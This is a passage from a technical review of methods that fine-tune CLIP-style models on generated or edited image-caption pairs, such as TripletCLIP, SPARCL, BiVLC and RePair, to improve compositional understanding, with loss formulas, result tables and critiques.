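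TripletCLIP may have done better on retrieval simply because it saw twice as many different images. Patel and colleagues partly tested this by training LaCLIP on 3 to 6 million photographs and TripletCLIP on half as many photographs plus their generated counterparts. TripletCLIP still did better on retrieval and SugarCrepe, while the two were about level on ImageNet, so the number of images doesn't explain the whole retrieval gain. But as with COCO-Counterfactuals, there was no comparison with generated images of unrelated captions, so it is unclear how much the pairing itself contributed.

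On Winoground, where both images are photographs and both captions were written by people, the group score instead fell from 25 correct items out of 400 to 17. However, these models are weak compared with OpenAI's own ViT-B/32, which labels 63% of ImageNet images correctly, and a model that often fails to recognize objects is unlikely to do well at judging how they are arranged.

### Separating the captions from the images

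On the smaller CC3M, Patel and colleagues also trained a version called NegImage, which used the generated images but not the altered captions. They trained it to match each original caption to its photograph among all the photographs and generated images. Retrieval in this table is the average R@5 on MS-COCO and Flickr30k.

| Model | Altered captions | Generated images | SugarCrepe | Retrieval | ImageNet |
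|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCLIP | No | No | 54.09% | 8.19% | 3.79% |
| NegImage | No | Yes | 56.28% | 9.20% | 4.48% |
| NegCLIP++ | Yes | No | 61.69% | 8.36% | 3.84% |
| TripletCLIP | Yes | Yes | 63.49% | 16.42% | 7.31% |

Generated images alone helped little. Patel and colleagues suspect that images contain too much low-level detail to work well as wrong answers. Another explanation is that NegImage could learn to reject any image that looks generated, because its generated images are always wrong answers. TripletCLIP removes that shortcut by pairing each generated image with its own caption.

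NegImage is the only test of the loss in the caption-to-image direction. Patel and colleagues didn't test TripletCLIP with either half of its loss removed, or try a version that compares each caption with both photographs and generated images while the altered captions are also present.

On SugarCrepe, the choice of language model used to write captions mattered more than the images did. NegCLIP++ scored 61.69% with captions by Mistral and 56.00% with captions by Gemma-2b, a smaller model. Adding images to Mistral's captions raised the score by only 1.8 points.

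A further test ran the models trained on CC12M on 50,000 pairs from TripletData itself. The text score was 52.69% for the baseline, 36.50% for NegCLIP++ and 92.25% for TripletCLIP. NegCLIP++ was trained with Mistral's captions only as wrong answers, and it did worse than the baseline when those captions were right. This is direct evidence that false captions without images can teach a model to reject a writing style. TripletCLIP's score is harder to attribute to an understanding of meaning. Patel and colleagues attribute part of it to "spurious correlations", and one such correlation would be that machine-altered captions go with generated images. TripletCLIP's image score was much lower, at 66.82%, which is consistent with a loss that never required the model to choose between an original and a generated image for a given caption.

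Patel and colleagues also froze one encoder at a time. When they froze a pretrained image encoder and trained a new text encoder, TripletCLIP scored 62.27% on SugarCrepe, slightly below LaCLIP's 63.73%. When they froze a pretrained text encoder and trained a new image encoder, TripletCLIP scored 69.23% and LaCLIP 58.86%. A frozen text encoder cannot learn to score altered captions lower, so the second result is evidence that the image vectors really improved. It isn't conclusive, because an image encoder could move the vectors of all photographs closer to the typical wording of original captions.

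Results were less favourable when fine-tuning OpenAI's pretrained CLIP. The SugarCrepe score rose from 73.06% to 82.46%, compared with 74.73% for plain fine-tuning. But ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.31% to 45.92%, and R@5 for text retrieval on MS-COCO fell from 74.9% to 55.6%. Plain fine-tuning under similar settings also lowered these scores, to 49.95% and 68.9%, so the settings explain most of the ImageNet loss but less than a third of the retrieval loss. The generated images greatly improved retrieval in training from scratch, but they did not prevent these losses in a model that was already strong.

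### SPARCL: borrowing from the photograph

SPARCL also generates images, but is designed to keep them close to the original photograph. Li and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data*, took 82,783 MS-COCO photographs with five captions each. For every caption, the language model Llama 2 wrote one version with a different meaning and one paraphrase, called a hard positive, that still fits the photograph. Including both makes it harder for CLIP to treat machine-written text as a sign that a caption is wrong.

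A fast generator then draws an image for each new caption in eight steps. Such a generator receives the caption as a sequence of vectors, one for each token. The sequence has a fixed length, so padding fills the places after the caption's end. Li and Li rely on earlier work which found that the vectors before the end mostly determine what the picture shows, and the padding mostly its style. They replace the padding with a CLIP vector of the photograph:

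$$\hat{e}=\langle e_1,e_2,\ldots,e_k,\underbrace{f,\ldots,f}_{L-k\ \text{times}}\rangle$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_k$ are the vectors of the new caption up to its end marker, $L$ is the length of the sequence, and $f$ is the photograph's vector. The caption can still change the content freely, while the photograph influences the look. In one example, a child holding a phone became a child holding a selfie stick. The generator placed the child in a street without the photograph's vector, but used a single-colour background with it, which was closer to the original.

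A second step, AdaIN, reduces the remaining difference in style. It takes the features of the generated image, $x$, and gives them the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the photograph's features, $y$:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

A decoder turns the result back into an image. Both steps are meant to shrink the accidental differences $e_k$ and the shared difference $b$ in the earlier equation. Unlike an edit, neither step keeps specific parts of the photograph in place.

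### How the adaptive margin discounts doubtful samples

Some generated images still fail to match their captions. SPARCL handles them during training with a margin loss, which it adds to a contrastive loss. Let $d$ be the score of a supposedly correct pairing minus the score of a supposedly wrong one. The margin loss is $\max(0,m-d)$, so it is zero once the correct pairing leads by at least the margin $m$. Li and Li let the margin depend on $d$:

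$$m=\begin{cases}d & \text{if } d<\beta\\[2pt] m_0\left(1+\gamma\,\dfrac{m_0-d}{m_0-\beta}\right) & \text{if } \beta\le d\le m_0\\[6pt] m_0 & \text{if } d>m_0\end{cases}$$

They chose $m_0=0.005$, $\beta=-0.02$ and $\gamma=1$. If CLIP scores the two pairings equally, the margin and the loss are both 0.006. If the wrong pairing scores 0.01 higher, the loss rises to 0.018, and at 0.02 higher it reaches 0.03. When the difference exceeds 0.02, the loss drops to zero, because they assume that CLIP is right and the label is wrong.

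That assumption resembles the selection step in COCO-Counterfactuals, which also relied on CLIP. A large error can mean that the image generation failed or that CLIP has learned the distinction badly, and the margin loss ignores the sample in either case. The contrastive loss has no such cutoff, so CLIP still trains on the doubtful sample as if its label were correct. The method therefore discounts doubtful samples without filtering them out.

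The margin loss also applies to easier comparisons. It trains the model to score a close but wrong caption above captions of unrelated images, and it gives ten times the weight to comparisons between correct captions and other real captions. When Li and Li kept only the comparisons with close alternatives, scores rose on ARO and VL-CheckList but fell on SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++. They suggest that the easy comparisons stop the model from relying too much on oddities in the altered captions.

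### SPARCL's gains, and the failed edits

Li and Li fine-tuned ViT-B/32 and compared it with other versions of the same model:

| Training of CLIP | ARO | VL-CheckList | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 59.8% |
| Real data | 64.1% | 72.8% | 79.9% | 62.3% |
| NegCLIP | 76.0% | 74.6% | 82.5% | 64.9% |
| SPARCL | 77.2% | 79.2% | 87.1% | 66.1% |

SPARCL improved on training with real data alone by 7.2 points on SugarCrepe and 6.4 on VL-CheckList, where it also beat COMO's 76.9%. The ARO result is slightly weaker evidence because Li and Li used 5% of ARO's relation and attribute items to choose their settings.

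By adding one component at a time, they showed where the gains came from. The numbers are averages over the four tests.

| Training | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 69.33% | 69.86% |
| With generated images only | 69.79% | 70.54% |
| With new captions only | 73.99% | 74.85% |
| With both | 74.51% | 76.35% |
| With both, images closer to the photographs | 75.58% | 77.01% |
| With a fixed margin | 76.97% | 77.60% |
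| With the adaptive margin | 77.38% | 77.93% |

As in TripletCLIP, most of the gain came from the captions. Adding ordinary generated images to them raised scores by another 0.5 points for the small model and 1.5 for the large one. Making the images resemble the photographs added a further 1.1 and 0.7 points, so similarity to the original matters, but its effect on these tests is small. Adapting the margin to each sample added less than half a point.

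In all four tests, the model must choose the right caption for a single image. Generated images ought to help most when the model must choose between two images instead, so the table may understate their value.

The hard positives had a larger effect. Removing them from a version of SPARCL that already lacked the margin loss lowered its average from 75.58% to 72.79%. The resulting model scored 57.99% on SugarCrepe++, below the original CLIP, although its SugarCrepe score was a point higher.

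The supplement to *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data* compares SPARCL's images with those of StyleAligned, a method that transfers the look of one image to another by sharing attention. StyleAligned needs the noise from which the generator would reproduce the photograph, and finding it is a computationally demanding step that Prompt-to-Prompt also requires for real images. With the same captions and no margin loss, StyleAligned's images gave an average of 74.65%, against 75.58% for SPARCL's. In one case, StyleAligned failed to change the content of a photograph of a person on skis to fit a caption about a person on rollerblades on a grassy hill. Li and Li suspect that the photograph constrains the generator too strongly.

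They extend this explanation to zero-shot image editors, which alter a photograph on request without special training for each image, and say these bring limited improvements. But the experiment tested only StyleAligned, so their claim about editors in general rests on analogy. StyleAligned scored 74.65%, almost the same as the 74.51% from ordinary generated images. A method that stays close to the photograph but sometimes misses the change was about as useful here as one that follows the caption but redraws everything else. The same trade-off appeared in COCO-Counterfactuals.

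### Sets built from blocks, and single decisive changes

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets*, control the layout of generated images more closely. GPT-4o lists the objects in a scene and assigns each a position, an image generator draws each object as a separate block, and a final generation step blends the blocks into one picture. Early in that step, each block forms mostly independently of the others, and later the description of the whole scene mainly guides the result. Adding, removing or changing blocks produces sets of related pictures. The loss compares every image with every caption within a set but uses only the real pairs between sets. In a sample of 3,000 changes, 99.6% of attributes, 98.8% of positions and 95.2% of relationships came out as intended. After training on these sets and on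 scenes stitched together from real photographs, CLIP's image score on Winoground rose from 11.3% to 19.5%, or about 33 more items out of 400. This gain is much larger than COMO's or VisMin's, but the score is still below the 25% expected from guessing, and the group score rose by only one point. Adding the generated images to the stitched photographs raised the image score by 2.2 points, so other parts of the method contributed most of the gain. A classifier trained on the model's image vectors remained about as accurate, averaging 78.50% over 20 datasets compared with 78.96% before.

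*CF-VLM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from CounterCurate's, concentrates on single changes that decide whether a caption fits, such as a red apple becoming green or a player missing a ball instead of hitting it. One part of its loss requires the original caption to score higher with the original image than with the closest altered one. Another requires the original pair to score higher than the altered pair. Both pairs match, so this second part may simply train CLIP to score photographs higher. Using altered captions and images together raised ARO accuracy for ViT-B/32 to 89.35%, from 71.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. Altered captions alone gave 78.65% and altered images alone 78.25%, making this the clearest case in which the two together did much more than either alone. But the model labelled only 8.83% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 63% for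 the original CLIP. Either the training destroyed most of CLIP's general ability or this figure comes from a model trained from scratch. In both cases, the other gains are hard to compare with those of SPARCL or VisMin.

### BiVLC: testing the choice between images

BiVLC (Bidirectional Vision-Language Compositionality) tests the choice that SugarCrepe leaves out, between two images for one caption. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024) generated four images for each of SugarCrepe's false captions. Annotators chose the best image or rejected all four, and in a second round they removed items in which the generated image also fitted the original caption. The two rounds removed 61% of the 7,512 items, leaving 2,933. Each remaining item has a photograph with its human caption and a generated image with its machine-written caption, and models receive the same text, image and group scores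 as on Winoground.

Miranda and colleagues also built two training sets from MS-COCO. TROHN-Text has 3.65 million false captions written by a language model. TROHN-Img has 296,070 items, each with a photograph, its caption, one of the more plausible false captions and an image generated from that false caption. They compared training on these sets with plain fine-tuning and with GNM, a version of CLIP that another team had trained on edited MS-COCO images. All the models are ViT-B/32.

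| Training of CLIP | SugarCrepe | BiVLC text | BiVLC image | BiVLC group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.56% | 75.83% | 52.40% | 49.06% |
| Real data | 84.66% | 82.75% | 63.89% | 60.96% |
| NegCLIP | 85.64% | 80.74% | 61.95% | 58.75% |
| GNM (edited images) | 81.83% | 81.32% | 60.86% | 57.96% |
| TROHN-Text | 93.40% | 78.18% | 62.19% | 57.48% |
| TROHN-Img | 89.40% | 88.54% | 71.84% | 69.25% |
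| People | 98.93% | 90.40% | 93.00% | 86.80% |

Training on TROHN-Img raised the group score by 20 points, but plain fine-tuning accounts for 12 of those. The other eight points are the best evidence so far that newly generated images can help a model choose between images. The model gained them even though, by Miranda and colleagues' estimate, about 61% of the TROHN-Img items are faulty or ambiguous, the same share that annotators removed from the test.

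GNM offers the closest comparison here between editing and regenerating, and it scored lower than plain fine-tuning. Its replacement-only data doesn't fully explain this, because even on BiVLC's replacement items, GNM's group score was 65.75%, compared with 69.94% for plain fine-tuning and 76.61% for TROHN-Img. These results show that editing an image to make the second one doesn't guarantee a useful pair, but they don't show that regeneration is better in general, because the datasets also differ in their captions and generators.

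Swaps remained hard for TROHN-Img. On items where two words are exchanged, for example to change which of two animals is black, its group score was 27.86%, compared with 20.89% for plain fine-tuning. BiVLC scores can also be improved without new training data. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* reports that comparing parts of captions with parts of images, without retraining, raised the group score of the largest SigLIP 2 by more than 22 points. Most of the gain came from better performance at choosing the image that matches a caption.

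### Do models exploit the difference between real and generated images?

Every BiVLC item pairs a photograph with a generated image, and so does every TROHN-Img item. That leaves room for the shortcut suspected in COMO, which is to match captions and images by origin instead of content. The four individual choices in each item give some clues:

| Training of CLIP | Caption for the photograph | Caption for the generated image | Image for the human caption | Image for the machine-written caption |
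|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.32% | 89.50% | 69.21% | 82.82% |
| Real data | 89.06% | 91.75% | 72.79% | 90.86% |
| TROHN-Text | 93.25% | 83.87% | 71.05% | 90.59% |
| TROHN-Img | 92.12% | 95.33% | 81.45% | 90.15% |

Training on TROHN-Text made CLIP better at choosing captions for photographs and worse at choosing them for generated images. The model had learned to favour the human-written caption for both, which raises its score on SugarCrepe because all the images there are photographs. It has the highest SugarCrepe score of the models that Miranda and colleagues trained.

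The last two columns suggest a preference for generated images. CLIP without fine-tuning found the right image for 83% of machine-written captions but 69% of human ones, in line with the bias towards generated images that *Invisible Relevance Bias* found in retrieval. TROHN-Img narrowed that gap from 14 points to 9, while plain fine-tuning widened it to 18. Part of TROHN-Img's higher image score may therefore come from correcting this preference and not from recognising scenes better. Averaged over the two kinds of caption, its accuracy in choosing images was 4 points higher than plain fine-tuning's, half its lead in image score.

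Miranda and colleagues tested the shortcut directly. Using the TROHN-Img data, they trained one classifier to tell photographs from generated images and another to tell human captions from machine-written ones. They then matched images and captions using only these classifications. On BiVLC, the image classifier was right for every image, but the caption classifier was right for only 57% of captions, or 61% when it used the text encoder trained on TROHN-Img.

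Matching by type gave group scores of 19.64% and 26.42%, far below the trained model's 69.25%, so the shortcut cannot explain most of that model's success. The text scores were much higher, at 66.69% and 75.04%. Miranda and colleagues compare these with a chance level of 25%, but 50% is more appropriate, because once the classifier has identified the real image, it only has to decide which of the two captions looks more human-written, and that one decision determines both matches. Even so, the wording reveals the correct match in two thirds to three quarters of the items.

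The same classifiers chose the right caption for 74.59% and 77.65% of SugarCrepe items, about as often as the original CLIP, which also uses the image. The wording of SugarCrepe's captions evidently still contains clues to which one is right. The classifiers had trained on false captions that a language model wrote with SugarCrepe's templates. A contrastive model trained on similar captions could learn the same clues, which makes TROHN-Text's 93.40% less impressive.

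Miranda and colleagues' second argument against the shortcut is that the models choose captions about equally well for photographs and generated images. This argument is weaker, because a model that matches by type would also do equally well on both.

Their classifier test rules out the shortcut as the whole explanation, but the shortcut may still have contributed to the eight points that TROHN-Img gained over plain fine-tuning. A model can combine a weak clue from the wording with partial knowledge of the scene to get items right when neither would be enough alone. Testing the same models on pairs in which both images are photographs, or both are generated, would remove the clue from the images. On Winoground, which is such a test, TripletCLIP's group score fell, while Jia and colleagues' rose by one point.

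## CLIP-IN: training on millions of image-editing examples

Developers of image editors need pictures before and after a described change, which is much the same data as the projects described so far need. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reuses such data instead of creating its own. Its method, CLIP-IN, trains on UltraEdit, a public set of about 4 million editing examples, together with 18 million web images that have long captions. CLIP-IN improved the older CLIP considerably and SigLIP 2 much less. The experiments do not establish how much of the improvement came from the edits.

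### What UltraEdit contains

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) built the UltraEdit dataset to teach image generators to follow instructions such as "Change the hat into a crown." Each example has a source image, an instruction, and an edited image, with a caption for each image. A language model wrote the instructions and the captions for the edited images, guided by examples from human raters.

The source images are redrawings, although Wang and colleagues describe them as real and count this as an advantage over TripletCLIP's data. Zhao and colleagues started from captioned images, mostly photographs, added noise to each one, and used SDXL-Turbo (the generator that TripletCLIP also used) to turn it back into a picture, guided by its caption. The result resembles the original and serves as the source image. Prompt-to-Prompt then produces the edited image from the same noise. In 2.6% of the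 examples, the generator confined the change to a marked region, but the source image is still a redrawing.

Both images come from the same generator, as in COCO-Counterfactuals, so a model cannot tell them apart by spotting which one is a real photograph. The selection step is also similar. The program ran 100 times for each example, and automatic measures, including CLIP's directional similarity, removed the poor results.

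Many of the edits are not minimal. Among the examples used to guide the language model, one turns a skateboard into a flying carpet, changing a single object, but another replaces a horse, a sled and a woman with a spaceship. The mix of edits is also uneven. Changes of colour make up 2.8% of the examples without a marked region, changes of quantity fall into a mixed category of 8.8%, and changes of position have no category.

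The most common type of edit, at 22.7%, adds something to the picture, which causes a problem for contrastive training. In another guiding example, a family of dolphins is added around a person in a life jacket. The original caption mentions only the person and the water sports, so it still fits the edited picture, but CLIP-IN's training treats it as wrong.

### The symmetric hard-negative loss

One of Wang and colleagues' examples changes a cat's bow tie from yellow to red. It yields two right pairings and two wrong ones:

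| | Caption with the yellow tie | Caption with the red tie |
|---|---|---|
| Image with the yellow tie | Right | Wrong |
| Image with the red tie | Wrong | Right |

Write $v_i$ and $t_i$ for the vectors of source image $i$ and its caption, and $v'_i$ and $t'_i$ for those of the edited image and its caption. For a batch of $N$ examples, the building block of the loss is

$$\ell(a;b,b')=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot b_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(e^{a_i\cdot b_k/\tau}+e^{a_i\cdot b'_k/\tau}\right)}$$

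and the full loss uses it four times:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HN}}=\ell(v;t,t')+\ell(v';t',t)+\ell(t;v,v')+\ell(t';v',v)$$

The first two terms train the model to choose the right caption for each source image and each edited image. The last two train it to choose the right image for each caption. These last two terms include the direct choice between an original image and its altered counterpart, which TripletCLIP's loss lacked.

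The formula equals exactly four times CLIP's ordinary loss on a batch of $2N$ image-caption pairs in which partners always appear together, because every denominator covers all $2N$ captions or all $2N$ images. Awal and colleagues trained on VisMin the same way, just by arranging the batches.

### What the long captions add

Web captions are usually short and leave out most of what a picture shows. Wang and colleagues used InternVL2, a model that describes images in words, to write captions averaging about 300 tokens for the 18 million web images.

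CLIP's text encoder cannot process captions of that length because it has learned position vectors for only 77 tokens. Wang and colleagues replaced those vectors with rotary position encodings, which rotate a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its place in the text. Attention between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are, so the encoder can handle longer texts. To preserve the encoder's existing abilities, they first trained the new version to reproduce the old one's output on captions cut to 77 tokens.

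The main training then combines three losses: CLIP's loss on the web images with their short captions (weight 1), the same loss with the long captions (weight 0.1), and the symmetric loss on the edits (weight 0.1). The amount of long-caption data mattered most for finding images by long descriptions. Increasing it from 18 to 30 million image-caption pairs raised the average score on that task from 76.4% to 85.1%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 77.0% to 76.2%.

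### How much the edits contribute

Wang and colleagues trained ViT-L/14, the CLIP model that Awal and colleagues used, using different parts of the method. Mean retrieval is the average of four scores, for text and image retrieval on Flickr30k and MS-COCO.

| Training of CLIP | ImageNet | Mean retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 62.5% |
| Edits | 76.6% | 72.0% |
| Long captions | 76.8% | 71.0% |
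| Both, with NegCLIP's loss on the edits | 73.9% | 70.7% |
| Both, with TripletCLIP's loss on the edits | 74.2% | 71.1% |
| Both, with the symmetric loss on the edits | 77.0% | 73.1% |

Edits alone raised mean retrieval by 9.5 points and long captions alone by 8.5, but the two together raised it by only 10.6. Such similar gains from very different additions, with little more from combining them, would be expected if most of each gain came from further training that the runs had in common. Testing this would require the same fine-tuning on only the web images and short captions from the full method, but the table has no row for such a run. In Le and colleagues' experiments, unedited photographs produced almost all of the gain on Flickr30k.

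The safest estimate of the edits' contribution is therefore the gain from adding them to training that already used the long captions, which was 2.1 points on retrieval and 0.2 on ImageNet. These gains depended on the loss. With NegCLIP's or TripletCLIP's loss, adding the edits barely changed retrieval and lowered ImageNet accuracy by about three points. This suggests that having the model choose between an original image and its edited version is a valuable part of training on edits, though Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs to show how much these scores vary by chance.

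The 72.0% for edits alone is also in doubt. A table in the paper's appendix lists a mean retrieval score of 65.5% and an ImageNet accuracy of 76.3% for a model trained without long captions. The two runs may differ in some other setting, but if the lower figure is correct, the edits and the ordinary training together added only three points.

To compare edits with newly generated images, Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 1.4 million examples from UltraEdit and on 1.4 million from TripletCLIP's dataset:

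| Training data | ImageNet | Mean retrieval | Flickr30k text / image | MS-COCO text / image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripletCLIP's data | 76.3% | 70.58% | 92.0% / 77.6% | 64.8% / 47.9% |
| UltraEdit | 75.8% | 72.9% | 92.9% / 78.3% | 69.2% / 51.1% |

UltraEdit's 2.3-point lead on retrieval may not mean that close edits are better training data than redrawn scenes, because more than 80% of that lead comes from MS-COCO, one of UltraEdit's sources. Zhao and colleagues list 164,000 images from MS-COCO and 31,783 from Flickr30k, the sizes of the complete collections, so the training data may include redrawn versions of the test photographs. TripletCLIP's images and captions come from general web collections. On ImageNet, where UltraEdit has no such advantage, it was half a point behind TripletCLIP. Using all 4 million UltraEdit examples closed that gap but did not improve retrieval further.

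### Edits inside LLaVA-1.5

Many multimodal models use CLIP's image encoder, so Wang and colleagues also tested their own encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, which passes image features to a language model that answers questions. One of the tests was MMVP, the set of photograph pairs that CLIP encodes similarly. In this version, a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the questions about both photographs correctly, according to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). Another was MMBench, a broader test of image understanding.

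| Training of the image encoder | MMVP | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 24.7% | 64.3% |
| Edits | 22.1% | 68.4% |
| Long captions | 20.9% | 67.1% |
| Both | 28.0% | 72.9% |

Edits alone made LLaVA-1.5 worse at the test of fine visual differences, where they should help most. Long captions alone made it even worse, but the two together made it better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data complement each other. They may be right, since a model can learn details from edits and context from long captions, but the results could also come from large random variation between runs. On MMBench, each kind of data helped on its own.

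When the image encoder matched MMVP photographs to captions without a language model, the version trained without long captions scored 20.7%, compared with 20.0% for the original CLIP and 26.1% for the full method. The edits have therefore not been shown to improve MMVP scores by themselves, with or without a language model. DIVA, which improves CLIP's image encoder using feedback from an image generator and no captions, scored 25.2% on the matching test and 31.3% inside LLaVA-1.5.

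### Smaller gains on stronger encoders

Wang and colleagues applied the full method to newer models as well. DFN is a larger model of CLIP's type, trained on more carefully filtered web data. These are the results at the lowest image resolution, before and after training, with MMVP again as a matching test:

| Model | MMVP | Mean retrieval | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 18.5% → 30.4% | 60.7% → 72.9% | 75.5% → 76.3% |
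| DFN | 39.9% → 41.5% | 74.8% → 75.6% | 83.4% → 83.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 35.6% → 36.3% | 76.4% → 78.8% | 83.2% → 83.4% |

The matching test has only 135 pairs of photographs, 15 for each of nine kinds of difference, according to *un²CLIP* (2025). After training, CLIP matched 16 more pairs correctly, DFN two more and SigLIP 2 one more. SigLIP 2 gained four pairs on position and viewpoint but lost three elsewhere. The reported results also show SigLIP 2 rising from 35.6% to 36.3% at a higher resolution, but all nine of its category scores after training are identical to those of a DFN model, so one row may be a copying error. None of CLIP's 16 additional pairs involved orientation, number or position, changes that UltraEdit rarely or never covers.

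CLIP's large gain on MMVP is less impressive than it looks, because the test was built from image pairs that the original CLIP confuses. CLIP therefore starts with an unusually low score, and almost any training that rearranges its vectors could bring it closer to other models. SigLIP 2 doesn't have this disadvantage, and it may have already learned from its much larger training set most of what UltraEdit and the long captions offer.

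SigLIP 2 still has plenty of room to improve. It fails almost two thirds of the MMVP pairs. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, tested it on pairs of images that differ by one controlled edit and found a group score of 13.9%, which is below chance. Some kinds of further training can also improve models of this family. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that a different training method, using ordinary captions, considerably improved the first SigLIP on tests of compositionality, while plain fine-tuning brought only marginal gains.

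On Winoground, the older CLIP's text score rose from 28.3% to 35.5%, its image score from 10.5% to 13.5% and its group score from 7.5% to 9.5%, or about 29, 12 and 8 more items out of 400. The gain is larger than VisMin's, but the image and group scores remain below chance. CLIP also improved from 73.8% to 79.4% on SugarCrepe. However, SugarCrepe uses MS-COCO photographs, and *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that models trained on MS-COCO may have an unfair advantage there.

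The later *Beyond Image-Text Pairs* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the first SigLIP on VarFamily-40K, a much smaller and cleaner set of edits than UltraEdit. To make each example, a language model changed one phrase in an MS-COCO caption, and FLUX.2 Klein, a recent image editor, altered the real photograph to match. Another model then judged all four image-caption pairings separately, and the filter kept an example only if both images matched their own captions and neither matched the other's. This rule excludes additions like the dolphins, which leave the original caption true. The training also rewards directional similarity, the measure Le and colleagues used to rank their images. The results are hard to interpret because SigLIP's starting scores were unusually low.

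On held-out edits, the group score of the larger SigLIP model rose from 44.74% to 63.06%, and that of the smaller one from 49.13% to 63.84%. On Winoground, the larger model's group score rose from 3.75% to 7.25%, while the smaller model's group score fell from 5.25% to 5.00% and its image score from 8.25% to 6.00%. Both Winoground group scores after training were lower than the 12.2% and 10.2% that Delisle and Perona measured for SigLIP models of these two sizes without this training.

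The same doubt applies to classification. Sun and colleagues report that training raised the larger model's accuracy on CIFAR100 from 36.21% to 50.33%, but *Long Story Short* (2025) gives 72.3% for a SigLIP model without this training. Some of the apparent gain may therefore be a partial recovery of accuracy lost to a faulty test set-up.

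## RePair: editing the images a model wrongly retrieves

In the datasets described so far, the edits came from a word-swapping program or a language model, without regard to which distinctions CLIP gets wrong. RePair, Liu and colleagues' method, starts from images that CLIP wrongly retrieves. In their main example, a caption describes someone playing chess alone, and CLIP retrieves a photograph of several players at a chess board. An image editor removes the other players. The edited picture now fits the caption and becomes a hard positive, a match that looks different from the caption's own photograph. The unedited picture becomes a hard negative.

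Liu and colleagues compared RePair with eight earlier methods on ordinary retrieval, and RePair had the best R@1 in all four settings. Their version of COCO-Counterfactuals did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, and their version of TripletCLIP did worse. However, they did not use the published COCO-Counterfactuals pairs, and several numbers in the comparison are hard to reconcile.

### From a search result to an edited pair

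For each training caption, CLIP ranks all the training images, and a program keeps the highest-ranked image that doesn't belong to the caption. For each image, the program keeps the five highest-ranked wrong captions, because rewriting a caption takes much less work than editing a picture. Liu and colleagues call these results retrieval failures, but only some of them are mistakes, since a wrong image is kept even if CLIP ranked the right one above it.

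Many images counted as wrong retrievals do match the caption, since one caption can fit several photographs. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore checks whether each query matches its own partner in the dataset and whether the retrieved item is already a good match. It rejected images mostly because they already fitted the caption (68% of rejections on Flickr30k and 74% on MS-COCO).

People reviewed 400 of Gemini's decisions and agreed with 82.0% of them, including 90.2% of its acceptances. The paper describes the sample as 200 accepted and 200 rejected cases, but its statistics fit 266 accepted and 134 rejected. If so, Gemini accepted 26 cases that were not genuine errors and rejected 46 genuine errors that could have been used.

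Gemini then writes an editing instruction from the query and the wrong result. One example is "Change the two boys to a boy and a girl." For captions, Gemini also carries out the edit. For images, the 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 Klein applies the instruction three times with different random noise, and a program keeps the version closest to the unedited image:

$$I'=\underset{I'_m}{\arg\max}\;\cos\big(v(I),\,v(I'_m)\big)$$

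Here $I$ is the retrieved image, $I'_1$ to $I'_3$ are the edited versions, and $v$ gives an image's vector. The rule favours small changes, but it does not check whether the edit worked. If one version came back identical to $I$, it would have a similarity of 1 and be selected. The directional similarity that Le and colleagues used would not reward an unchanged image. Complete failures seem to be rare, since people later judged that 95% of the selected images matched the query.

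The process produced about 47,000 edited captions and 60,000 edited images. If the search covered every training image and caption, as the published algorithm specifies, there were 290,000 candidates and the checks removed 63% of them.

### The 3 × 3 loss

Liu and colleagues keep CLIP's ordinary loss for the original image-caption pairs. The edited material enters only through a second loss, computed on small groups of three images and three captions. Each group starts from an image $I_1$ and its caption $T_1$, and adds two more pairs:

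- $T_2$ is a wrong caption that CLIP ranks highly for $I_1$, and $I_2$ is an image that matches it.
- $I_3$ is a wrong image that CLIP ranks highly for $T_1$, and $T_3$ is a caption that matches it.

Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$ in a group, divided by the temperature. For $B$ groups, the local loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{grid}}=-\frac{1}{6B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left[\log\frac{e^{S^{(b)}_{ii}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{3}e^{S^{(b)}_{ik}}}+\log\frac{e^{S^{(b)}_{ii}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{3}e^{S^{(b)}_{ki}}}\right]$$

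and the total is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{grid}},\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

The local loss is CLIP's loss on a batch of three pairs, chosen so that the wrong answers are close to the right ones. At a temperature of 0.01, if every right pairing scores 0.30 and every wrong one 0.28, the local loss is about 0.24. If the wrong captions were instead 127 random ones that each scored 0.10, the caption-choosing loss for an image would be about 0.0000003.

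The group that starts from the lone player's photograph and caption contains the picture of several players as $I_3$, but not the edited picture. Under the paper's definitions, the edited picture appears as $I_2$ in groups where the caption about playing alone is the wrong caption. The edited and unedited chess pictures therefore appear together only if one of those groups also contains the unedited picture, either as its starting image or as its wrong image. Liu and colleagues write that the two are always contrasted together, but their formula does not guarantee this.

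The method allows the matching items $I_2$ and $T_3$ to be either edits or originals from the dataset, where every wrongly retrieved caption already has a photograph and every wrongly retrieved photograph has captions. Liu and colleagues do not report how many groups contain edited items.

### Retrieval on Flickr30k and MS-COCO

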